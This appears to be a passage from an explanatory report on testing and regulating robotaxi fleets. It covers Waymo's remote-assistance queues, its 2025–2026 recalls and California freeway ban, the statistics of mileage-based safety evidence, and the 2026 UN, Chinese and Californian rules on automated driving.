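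Whether the car accepts a remote agent's answer should depend on the harm a wrong answer could do. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car estimates a 90% chance that the bus's signals are on, or odds of 9 to 1, and that agents are right 99% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the odds fall to 9 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.09 to 1, so there is still an 8% chance that the signals are on. If the car acts on the more likely possibility, it will drive on. But it should stay where it is if passing a loading bus is more than about 11 times as bad as waiting needlessly, which is surely the case when waiting delays an empty car by a minute or so.

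The designers could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. But two people looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, so both would be wrong more often than the once in 10,000 times expected if their errors were independent. A safer rule might let a single agent tell the car to stay stopped, but let the car go only when its own sensors also indicate that the bus's signals are off. This would leave some cars stuck behind parked buses and make the queue longer.

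A track test with a model school bus would have shown that the car stops, and the tester might have ended the test there. Even if the test had included remote assistance, a careful remote helper on a quiet morning would almost certainly have answered the car correctly. To find the weakness, the tester would have had to send the car a wrong answer on purpose.

### Testing the car, the staff and the queue together

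In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme. TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres, observed training and daily work, and checked the programme against an industry guide to best practice. McNamara says the audit confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the guide, but he doesn't mention any test with a simulated surge or deliberately wrong answers. The audit took place in the same year as the blackout, so a good review of the staff evidently doesn't guarantee a good response to a crisis.

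A joint test for a blackout would connect the real queueing software and a full shift of trained agents to several hundred simulated cars. The testers would turn off the traffic signals in one district and add cars until the agents fell behind, while callers playing fire crews rang the hotline. They would record how long cars waited, how many were stopped in a traffic lane, and how soon a manager suspended the service. The simulated cars would have to be able to block one another, or the test would miss the problem Smith describes.

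The testers should also take away some of the staff. If half of the 70 agents in the model were busy with an emergency in another city, the remaining 35 could keep only 105 of the 400 cars driving, and the other 295 would stand still.

For school buses, the expected number of illegal passes caused by wrong answers is a product of three quantities:

passes per day = questions per day × chance of a wrong "No" × chance that the car acts on it

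Suppose a fleet's cars send remote agents 200 such questions a day about buses whose signals are on, the agents wrongly answer "No" once in 1,000 times, and the cars always accept the answer. The fleet would then make one illegal pass every five days on average. If the cars rejected nine out of ten wrong answers, the average would fall to one every 50 days.

Each quantity needs a different kind of evidence. Testers can measure how often the car accepts a false "No" by sending it many on a closed track. They can measure the agents' error rate by showing agents recorded scenes with known answers. Even if the agents made no mistakes, testers would need about 3,000 scenes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The number of questions has to come from the operator's own records, and the companies have refused to publish even a total for questions of all kinds.

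The error rate may also change with the length of the queue. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, and an agent with a hundred cars waiting might well look less carefully at each picture. A useful test would add a few school-bus questions to the simulated blackout and check how many answers were right and how long they took.

It would also show whether the queue puts urgent cars first. Waymo told the city in March that it had created a triage system. If the agents in the model took requests in the order they arrived, a car blocking a fire engine would wait behind 120 others, most of which needed an agent to check whether a traffic light was out.

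## Waymo's recalls and freeway ban: one software fault in every car

In the blackout, Waymo's cars had to wait for its remote staff, but its recalls mostly concern the driving software, which thousands of cars share. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, and provide a remedy. Waymo filed at least five such recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The figures below come from its reports to NHTSA and, for November, from press accounts of those reports.

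| Filed | Fault | Cars | Events reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus still showed its stop signals | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 | Operating limits and map changes, 20 April |
| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | New software, 16–29 June, and changes to operations |
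| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving until Waymo has a full remedy |
| 19 November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for hand signals | 4,488 | A collision | New software, completed 6 November |

### A new fault in an old feature

In the school-bus fault, stopped cars wrongly judged that they were in the bus's way. Waymo's report to NHTSA traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as school buses, and it hadn't caused this behaviour before.

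The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove past its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send a correction ahead of the normal schedule. The last car received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

The regulator had opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of one incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) identifies the product under investigation as the fifth-generation driving system, used in an estimated 2,000 vehicles. The regulator was therefore examining the shared software from the start, as well as the car in the video.

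The violations continued after the update. The Austin school district had counted 20 by early January, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). GovTech reported that the district had told Waymo its updates were "clearly not working as intended". Two more violations followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January, the first after the remote agent wrongly answered "No".

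The regulator opened its November 2026 query because most of the violations it had identified came after the correction. The total number of violations is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

The period after the update was much longer, so a majority of incidents after it doesn't prove that the update failed. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the two months before the correction was complete and 60 in the nine or so school months since. The monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to about 7, while the fleet was growing. But if nearly all of the 60 happened before citations stopped in March, the rate in those four months would have been about 15, a much smaller improvement. Either way, the violations continued, and the regulator needs the dates and mileage to judge how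 much the update helped.

If remote agents' mistakes caused several of the later violations, the recall covered too little of the system, even if the software fix worked.

### Cones on the freeway

According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the events behind the freeway recalls began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn about closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The cars had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

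The June software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made two changes outside the cars: it improved how it identifies planned closures and made remote agents better able to help a car that has entered one. The recall formally covers the driving system, but its remedy extends to the cloud controller. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, although Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, was still reporting the return as new at the end of July.

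Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

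On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited two recent incidents. In one, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

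Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Highway 101 event to 5 November, the day before the update. Waymo's recall report dates what may be the same event to 9 November, which would mean that the update failed within three days. If it was the same event and Potter's date is right, it happened before the update and is no evidence against it. Waymo's date is probably the better one because the company has the cars' logs, but there may also have been two separate events.

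The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California has no authority over Phoenix, but cars there run the same software, so the reason for stopping applied there too. Waymo continued service on city streets and freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to freeways. The department has set no timetable, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on the remedy.

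The chronologies list 24 cars entering closed lanes or construction zones, 15 of them on three days. Copies of one program can all misread the same cones, but Waymo hasn't published whether the seven cars on 18 May entered at the same place. If they did, a central controller could have closed that lane to the fleet after the first entry. An evaluator could test this by placing cones on a track, letting one car make the mistake, and counting how many others repeat it before the controller stops them.

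### Why one event can lead to a recall of every car

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The event led Waymo to recall 3,791 cars, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

This makes sense when the fault is in shared software. If one car's brakes fail, an engineer has to find out whether its brake parts came from a bad batch, and the recall may cover only that batch. In its software recalls, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. The other 3,790 cars had the same defect, but either hadn't yet met deep water on a fast road or had driven into it without being seen.

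The size of the fleet makes it dangerous to wait for more evidence. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous event per million miles. A single car driving 100 miles a day would have one about every 27 years, and its owner might never learn of the fault. A fleet of 4,000 such cars drives 400,000 miles a day and would have one every two and a half days.

California had acted against a whole fleet before. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. According to a California State Assembly paper, the suspension covered both deployment and testing without a human operator. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, so the case wasn't only about the driving software. Waymo's restriction is narrower because it covers only the roads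 where the fault appeared, and the rest of the service is still running.

### A recall without a garage

When an ordinary car is recalled, the owner gets a letter and takes the car to a dealer. Waymo owns all its affected cars and can update them over the air, so it has nobody to notify and no reason to bring the cars in. When Waymo filed its report on the school-bus recall, every car had been running the corrected software for more than three weeks. Waymo mentions no withdrawal in the report, although Campus Safety Magazine wrote that the recall "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road".

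A "recall" is now often the legal record of a change that the company has already made. The record is still useful because it identifies the faulty software and gives the regulator something to enforce. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, defines the 1,212 recalled units as those with software older than the release of 7 November 2024. After the flood recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, because the company had supplied only an interim one.

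An operator can change much of a car's behaviour without rewriting the driving program. Within a day of the flood event, Waymo had made an interim change to the maps and weather rules so that its cars avoided fast roads at risk of flooding. This made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but no better at handling it, so an evaluator who tested one car in a flooded basin before and after the change might find no difference.

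The great advantage of over-the-air remedies is speed, since a company can use them to correct thousands of cars in a fortnight. But an over-the-air update can spread a fault just as quickly, and the faulty August release reached the cars this way.

### How many clean miles a fleet needs

Operators often support their safety claims with mileage. The 3/n limit used for the phone-packing robots also applies to n miles without an event. If events happen independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The table assumes each car drives 100 miles per day.

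| Claim | Clean miles needed | Time for one car | Time for 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one event per million miles | 3 million | 82 years | 7.5 days |
| Fewer than one per 100 million miles | 300 million | 8,200 years | 750 days |

No one could certify a single car this way, because it would wear out long before it had driven enough miles. Pooling the fleet's miles makes the calculation practical, but only by assuming that all 4,000 cars have the same driver, meaning the same version of the software on equivalent hardware. Waymo's fleet already strains this assumption, since the November recalls cover both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

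The miles also need to be varied. One car driving for 82 years would meet every kind of weather and thousands of school buses. A fleet can cover the same distance in a dry week in July, when schools are closed, and those failure-free miles would be almost worthless as evidence about school buses. For a hazard like this, it is better to count encounters than miles. If the cars stop correctly for 3,000 buses, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about one per 1,000 buses, regardless of distance.

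If seven cars misread the same set of cones, counting them as seven independent failures overstates the evidence about how the fleet handles cones in general. The same is true of successes, since a thousand cars passing one well-marked closure show only how the fleet handles that closure.

### What an update does to the old miles

The longer claim in the table takes 750 days to support, and Waymo changes its software far more often than that. It issued the hotfix for school buses 11 weeks after the August 2025 release. In 11 weeks, 4,000 cars drive about 31 million miles. If no event occurs in those miles, the upper limit on the event rate is one per 10 million miles by the time a new version arrives.

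Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a particular kind of event. The operator installs an update, and the cars drive another 3 million miles without one. The number of earlier miles that still count determines how low an event rate this record supports.

| View | Earlier miles counted | Total | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: start again | None | 3 million | One per million miles |
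| Discounted: keep a fifth | 20 million | 23 million | One per 7.7 million miles |
| Permissive: keep everything | 100 million | 103 million | One per 34 million miles |

The school-bus recall strongly supports the strict view. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, GovTech reported. The release that made cars drive past school buses is dated the following month, so those 100 million miles could not have revealed the fault.

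Still, the strict view is impractical. An operator that had to restart its count of miles after every change could never show a very low rate unless it stopped improving the software, and it might delay a needed correction to protect its record. Most updates also leave most of the car unchanged. If an update changes only how the car chooses where to drop off passengers, earlier miles remain good evidence about the brakes.

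Under the discounted view, the total is n(new) + w × n(old), where w is between 0 and 1. The table uses w = 0.2, but there is no obvious way to find the right value. An evaluator could set w separately for each hazard, close to 1 for brake failures and close to 0 for anything the changed code affects. But the August release shows how hard it is to tell what changed code affects. The engineers changed the predictions, but the dangerous behaviour came from the older feature for keeping out of priority vehicles' way. An evaluator who still counted the old miles for every unmodified feature would have counted them for the feature that went wrong.

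A single discount also hides the main uncertainty, which is whether the update introduced a new fault. Suppose one update in ten introduces a fault that causes an event every million miles, and the other nine cause no events. Before the cars drive anywhere, the chance of a new fault is 10%, and no number of old miles can reduce it. After 3 million clean miles, a fault of that size would have stayed hidden with a probability of only 5%, so the chance that it is there falls to:

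0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

On these figures, a week of clean driving by the whole fleet is much stronger evidence about the update than the previous 100 million miles. It seems best to use old miles for parts of the system whose behaviour demonstrably hasn't changed, and to assess the chance of a new fault separately, with new tests. A rarer fault would take longer to rule out. If it caused one event per 100 million miles, 3 million clean miles would barely reduce the 10% chance.

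### Tests before, during and after a release

Before a new software version reaches the road, engineers can check it for new faults by regression testing, which means running it on situations that earlier versions handled correctly. For a robotaxi, these can include recorded encounters with school buses, replayed in simulation. The tests show whether the new version has lost an ability that the old one had, but only in the situations engineers have collected. A replay can also mislead if the simulated bus doesn't respond to the car as a real one would.

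Waymo hasn't said publicly whether its tests of the August release included a situation where a car stops for a bus and its software then determines that the car is in the way. Such a test might well have caught the fault, since the car's behaviour changed between versions. Waymo says it validated the hotfix before sending it out, but doesn't describe the tests.

In a staged release, the operator first installs the new version on a few cars. This limits the harm if the version is bad and produces evidence from real roads, where cars still on the old version provide a comparison on the same days and in the same weather. But a small group drives few miles. If 200 of the 4,000 cars run the new version for 12 days, they cover 240,000 miles. A fault that causes an event every 10,000 miles would probably cause about 24 events in that distance, while one that causes an event every million miles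 has only a 21% chance of appearing at all.

The August release illustrates this weakness. It took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, and schools in Texas and Georgia were already open, yet the first known event came only after the broad deployment. Either the early cars met too few buses in the position that triggers the fault, or they made the error and Waymo's monitoring missed it. A staged release also reveals little about problems that depend on how many cars run the new software. If each car requests help slightly more often, 200 cars won't overload 70 remote agents, but 4,000 might.

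Rollback means returning the cars to an earlier software version. If it works, the old version's driving record becomes relevant again, which is better than relying on a hurried fix that has no record. For the school-bus fault, a version from before 20 August existed, and restoring it might have been faster than waiting for the hotfix. Waymo doesn't explain why it didn't do this. Other improvements may have made the newer version safer overall, even with the fault.

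Waymo probably had no earlier software version without the construction-zone fault. Its recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been there all along, and the company could only keep the cars off the freeway. Rollback can also fail because the maps and servers have changed since the old version was last used. An operator can check this by rolling back a small group of cars in normal service, timing the process and checking whether everything still works. This test provides evidence about the whole service and can't be done with a car that is disconnected from it.

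### Waymo's safety record and the case for the ban

Waymo has a serious reply to its critics. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Waymo says the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and it called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". A company spokesperson described the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology. Human drivers also make mistakes around school buses, and five of them passed the Austin bus on 12 January, as did one Waymo car.

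If the crash figures are right, Waymo's cars would have five serious crashes where human drivers would have 100, which matters more than the number of awkward videos. The freeway ban could lead to more deaths if passengers switch to human drivers who are more dangerous on the same roads. But Waymo began taking public riders on freeways only in November 2025 and paused twice in the following year, so most of its record probably comes from slower streets.

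A very good average can also hide a serious fault that appears only in rare situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a freeway closure, and the car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. That extra danger would raise its average crash rate by only about 1%, too little to notice in the overall figures. Nearly all of the added risk would fall on construction workers, who gain nothing from the passenger's faster trip.

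The absence of collisions in 11 incursions is limited evidence of safety, because the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision per incursion is still about 24%. Waymo had already tried to correct the problem in the spring, in June and on 6 November, so the department had good reason not to accept another update on the company's word. "Isolated" is also a poor description of these events, because they kept recurring in the same kind of place, with up to seven cars in a day.

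The department hasn't published a pass mark, so it is less clear what would count as proof. Suppose it asked Waymo to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they meet. Waymo would need 3,000 encounters in which no car entered a closure. A hundred cars with specialists on board, each passing two closures a night, could complete these in 15 nights. But if the cars kept passing the same 20 closures, they would pass each one 150 times and meet only 20 arrangements of cones. The department would do better to ask for many different closures, some of them badly marked, and to require that Waymo either keep the software version that passes or repeat the closure tests after each update.

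## The 2026 United Nations rules for automated driving

California's regulator still has to decide what Waymo must prove before its cars return to freeways, and other governments face a similar decision before they allow driverless cars at all. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which have largely the same technical content but different legal force.

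Both texts apply to road vehicles. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. The regulation does not cover warehouse robots or sidewalk delivery robots.

### Whom the two texts bind

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Once it is in force, a carmaker could have a driverless car approved in one country and sell it in others that apply the regulation. As of early December, though, it does not bind any carmaker. It was still a draft in a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, and governments have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. UN News, in *New global rules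 clear the road for driverless vehicles*, had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote.

The June vote established Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 treaty. The United States and China are members of that treaty but not of the 1958 one. The regulation places duties on governments rather than companies. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and should give written reasons if it finds it cannot. As a result, neither UN text yet governs Waymo in San Francisco or Baidu in Wuhan.

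### Audits and arguments in place of pass marks

A traditional vehicle regulation sets a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum braking distance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the World Forum that the new rules rely less on fixed tests. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and what it reports once the cars are on the road.

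The safety management system is the set of people and procedures through which a manufacturer controls risk over the life of its product. An approval authority audits it. Under the official guidance, the authority should check the company's safety policy, its chain of responsibility, its staff's competence and training, and its channels for passing on safety information (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). An audit can reveal things that testing a car would not, such as who can stop a bad software release.

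In the safety case, the manufacturer argues that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The guidance lets each manufacturer explain how it applies this benchmark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, supported adoption but told NHTSA that the benchmark has no objective measure. It also argued that regulating a company's processes "does not establish a safety performance floor".

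The alliance has a point, as TÜV SÜD's favourable audit of Waymo's remote assistance in the year of the blackout illustrates. But a list of fixed tests covers only the hazards that somebody thought of when writing it. A manufacturer that has to defend a safety case can at least be asked what happens when every car requests help at once.

The manufacturer has to support its safety case with simulation, track tests and drives on public roads. The authority then runs its own tests, partly to confirm the claims in the safety case. Proposed guidance from the European Commission, which GlobalAutoRegs describes, would let the assessor use simulation and test the system outside the conditions it was designed for. An assessor could therefore simulate 500 cars losing contact with their servers in one evening. The published summaries of the rules don't mention any duty to run such a simulation, and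 an assessor who works from a safety case about one car has little reason to think of it.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report serious events and failures, and each car must store data about its automated driving. These requirements do use the fleet, since pooled reports can reveal a rare fault much sooner than one car's reports could.

The manufacturer's choice of measures determines which problems its reports reveal. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that might give warning before a crash. The research used a collection of American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both are sensible measures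 of how one car drives, but a robotaxi standing in a blocked street isn't closing on anything, so its time to collision would suggest no danger. To detect a blackout queue, the manufacturer would need to count how many cars are stopped at once and measure how long they wait for an answer.

### Which computers and people are part of the driving system?

*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, quotes the rules' definition of an automated driving system (ADS) as the "collective hardware and software" that can perform the whole dynamic driving task continuously. That task is the real-time work of operating the vehicle, such as steering, braking and deciding when to change lanes. It excludes choosing the destination and planning the route.

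The definition as quoted doesn't require the hardware to be inside the car. If a remote server identified pedestrians for the car in real time, the server would seem to be part of the ADS, and the safety case would have to cover it. A server that only assigns passengers to cars would be outside the ADS.

The Wuhan outage shows a problem with defining the ADS by function. If Baidu's servers took no part in the driving, they were outside the ADS under that definition. Yet if the usual explanation is right, losing them stopped about a hundred cars, so a computer that plays no part in steering a car can still determine whether the car blocks the road.

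Remote staff are neither hardware nor software, so they fall outside the definition. iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* likewise treats the human user and the driving system as separate actors. A British proposal for the guidance goes further and describes remote intervention as a "non-ADS" strategy. A manufacturer could use that strategy to meet the regulation's requirement that the car respond when police tell it to pull over or move out of the way.

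This is a reasonable way to handle an unusual instruction, since a person may understand an officer's shouting better than a computer. But the car meets the requirement only when somebody answers. During the San Francisco blackout, even city dispatchers had to queue on Waymo's hotline. Testing the approved car with an attentive helper on the line would not have revealed this problem.

Another proposal for the guidance, which the group discussed at its July session, deals with cars that ask for advice. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean that the ADS needs support with tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire driving task. This definition is hard to apply to the Austin school bus case, where the car relied on an agent's "No" to make a tactical decision about whether to pass the bus. The car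 was arguably still driving, since it could have rejected the answer. But if it couldn't judge the bus's signals without help, it wasn't capable of the whole task alone at that moment.

### Nineteen mentions of "remote"

In April 2026, WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick, pointed out that the draft regulation referred to something "remote" 19 times but defined only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Remote termination means switching off the automated driving feature from a distance until somebody lifts the order.

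WMG asked for the second version of the rules to define the kinds of remote support, distinguish between monitoring, assistance and intervention, and specify which of them the regulation covers. It offered definitions drawn up alongside a forthcoming international standard, ISO 26361. There were precedents for such definitions. DGITM (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, cites a 2022 European regulation that defines a "remote intervention operator". French rules also distinguish the operator who intervenes from a supervisor who checks that procedures are followed.

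The missing definitions matter for reporting. One proposal from the spring would have shortened the guidance's list of reportable failures by dropping departures from the safety case's remote-support procedure, because they don't breach the requirements on the ADS itself (GlobalAutoRegs describes the proposal but not its outcome). Under that proposal, the Austin incident would probably still be reportable, since the car broke a traffic law. But if the safety case promises an answer within ten seconds and helpers take ten minutes one evening, the authority might never hear about it unless a car crashes or breaks a rule.

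Remote termination, the only kind of remote action the draft defines, can affect many cars at once. A British paper from the autumn lists it among the reasons a car may have to reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN's newer term for a minimal risk condition. If an operator discovered a dangerous fault and terminated the feature in every car at rush hour, it could block the streets as thoroughly as the Wuhan outage did. That might still be the right decision, but an evaluator would want to know whether the operator can clear the road in stages. The British delegation also listed the lack of a provision for recording remote terminations as a problem to correct.

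### What the working group has done since July

At its July session, the drafting group worked mainly on the guidance, which adds no legal obligations. The World Forum received the finished guidance in November (GlobalAutoRegs). The group had already listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects missing from the first version.

In October, the group met in Sydney, where Britain proposed dividing remote support into four categories.

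| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Remote termination | Somebody disables the automated driving feature from a distance |
| Remote fleet management | Staff observe the vehicles without driving them |
| Remote assistance | Staff provide information, and the ADS continues to drive |
| Remote driving | A distant person drives the vehicle |

Britain suggested first adding definitions without new requirements. Later amendments might specify what the ADS must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. That requirement would address the main weakness in the blackout, when cars were connected to the support service but nobody there was free to respond.

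The European Commission proposed a broader set of amendments at the same meeting. One would require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Another would divide responsibility between the vehicle manufacturer and the service operator. Testing the recovery plan would bring the number of towing crews and the order in which cars restart into the evaluation, whereas a written assurance that staff will recover the cars promptly would add very little to it.

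These are still proposals. The mandate for the second phase provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If Regulation 185 enters into force early in 2027, authorities could approve cars for a year or more before it defines remote assistance.

### When an update needs a new approval

Two older UN regulations, both in force since 2021, cover cybersecurity and software updates. Each requires an authority to certify the manufacturer's management system before approving a vehicle type, much as the new rules do for safety management.

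Regulation 155 deals with cyberattacks, and it covers more of the cloud than the definition of an ADS does. Its list of threats includes an attack that stops a server that vehicles rely on, and one of the matching safeguards is a way to restore the service after an outage. This safeguard would also help if the server failed without an attack. But the manufacturer's analysis starts from threats, so it could easily miss an ordinary overload or a mistake by the manufacturer's own engineers.

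Regulation 156 governs software updates. Before each release, the manufacturer has to determine and record whether the update affects a system that an authority has approved. If the update changes something the approval depends on, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the authority. An identification number links the approved software to its approval and changes whenever the approval changes.

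Much therefore depends on how the manufacturer first classifies a change. In a country with type approval, a change to how cars predict other road users' movements, like the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault, should go back to the authority. A manufacturer might still consider it routine because the feature that dealt with buses was unchanged. The working group's future tasks include reviewing system updates and their thresholds, so it is not yet settled which ADS updates must go back to the authority.

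Changes outside the car are even harder to classify. When Waymo's staff mark a district as blacked out, every car there changes how it treats dark traffic lights, although nobody has installed new driving software. The mark may count as data rather than as a software update. A change to the order in which remote agents see the cars' questions may also count as data, even though it could determine which car blocks an ambulance.

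The procedure is harder to apply to systems that learn. According to a UN paper on AI in vehicles, a regulated system doesn't keep learning on the road. Once engineers retrain it, the new version needs fresh validation and assessment and a controlled release under Regulation 156 (GlobalAutoRegs). A car fleet that learned like the phone-packing robots would therefore have to collect experience with one approved version and train the next one separately.

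The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October. Under its plan, an authority would examine how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes to its AI. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this would avoid a new approval for each model update. This approach would suit a fleet whose models change often, but the authority would depend on the company to catch a faulty version.

Reapproval can also delay safety corrections. If an authority had needed 60 days to approve Waymo's school-bus correction, cars would still have been waiting for it at the end of December 2025. It seems sensible to let a manufacturer immediately restrict what its cars do, for instance by keeping them off freeways, but to require a check before it releases software that gives them new behaviour. A correction like Waymo's does both, since it replaces a dangerous behaviour with one that nobody has yet seen on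 a large fleet. The authority could immediately allow such a correction on a few cars and examine the results before the rest receive it.

### China's standard and California's emergency rule

A Chinese representative told the UN working party that China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, follows the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests.

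The Chinese standard is more specific than the UN rules about where a car should stop. It requires a Level 4 car to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Proposed UN guidance leaves the end state open and gives stopping in the lane as one example. That requirement in the Chinese standard weakens the argument that any stop will do, since a lost connection alone shouldn't keep a car from reaching the roadside.

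It is less clear whether the final standard kept the June draft's clause requiring a car to cope by itself when communication or remote help fails. iFeng interpreted the clause as a ban on leaving the problem to remote staff. TechNode confirms that the final standard covers remote assistance, but the public summaries don't repeat the clause.

If the clause did survive, an inspector could test it by cutting one car's connection, then repeating the test with the connection working but nobody answering. Both tests would improve on what the industry has shown so far, but neither would show what happens when a hundred cars look for a place to stop along the same roadside at once.

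Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required manufacturers of driverless cars to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. They must also fit each car with a two-way voice device so that an official beside the car can speak to a remote human operator. When officials send a message marking out an emergency area, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

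That last duty applies to the whole fleet, so testing one car can't show that a manufacturer meets it. A test would have to include the people who receive the message, the servers that relay it, and enough cars to create a queue at the exits. The deadline appears to apply to the manufacturer's instruction, so a company could meet it while its cars were still stuck at dark traffic lights. Unlike Shanghai's rules, the law sets no minimum number of helpers per car.

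At the federal level, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include remote assistance and fleet operations, and the agency will take comments until at least 31 July 2027.

### One approved car, two different services

The UN rules require a type of vehicle to be evaluated together with its manufacturer. This is a considerable advance on inspecting a sample car, because the audit covers how the manufacturer develops, updates and monitors software that thousands of cars share. But the approval doesn't describe how a particular fleet operates.

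Suppose two operators each buy 280 cars of the same approved type and run them in cities with the same blackout. As in the earlier model, each moving car asks for help every three minutes, and each request takes one helper a minute. One operator employs twice as many helpers as the other.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved cars | 280 | 280 |
| Remote helpers | 70 | 35 |
| Cars driving | 210 | 105 |
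| Cars getting an answer | 70 | 35 |
| Cars waiting in line | 0 | 140 |
| Average stop | 1 minute | 5 minutes |

The vehicles, the software and the manufacturer's safety management are identical, so both fleets have the same approval. Regulation 185 includes a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic, which an authority could use against operator B. But each of B's cars behaves exactly as A's cars do, stopping to send a question and moving on when it receives an answer. The disruption comes from the ratio of cars to helpers, which the manufacturer may not control.

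There are good reasons to leave this out of the type approval. An authority in one country can't predict how many helpers an operator will employ in another, or how many towing crews a city will have. The authority can judge the car and the manufacturer once, and the city or state can judge the service when it issues an operating permit. Making every approval depend on local staffing would also defeat the purpose of mutual recognition.

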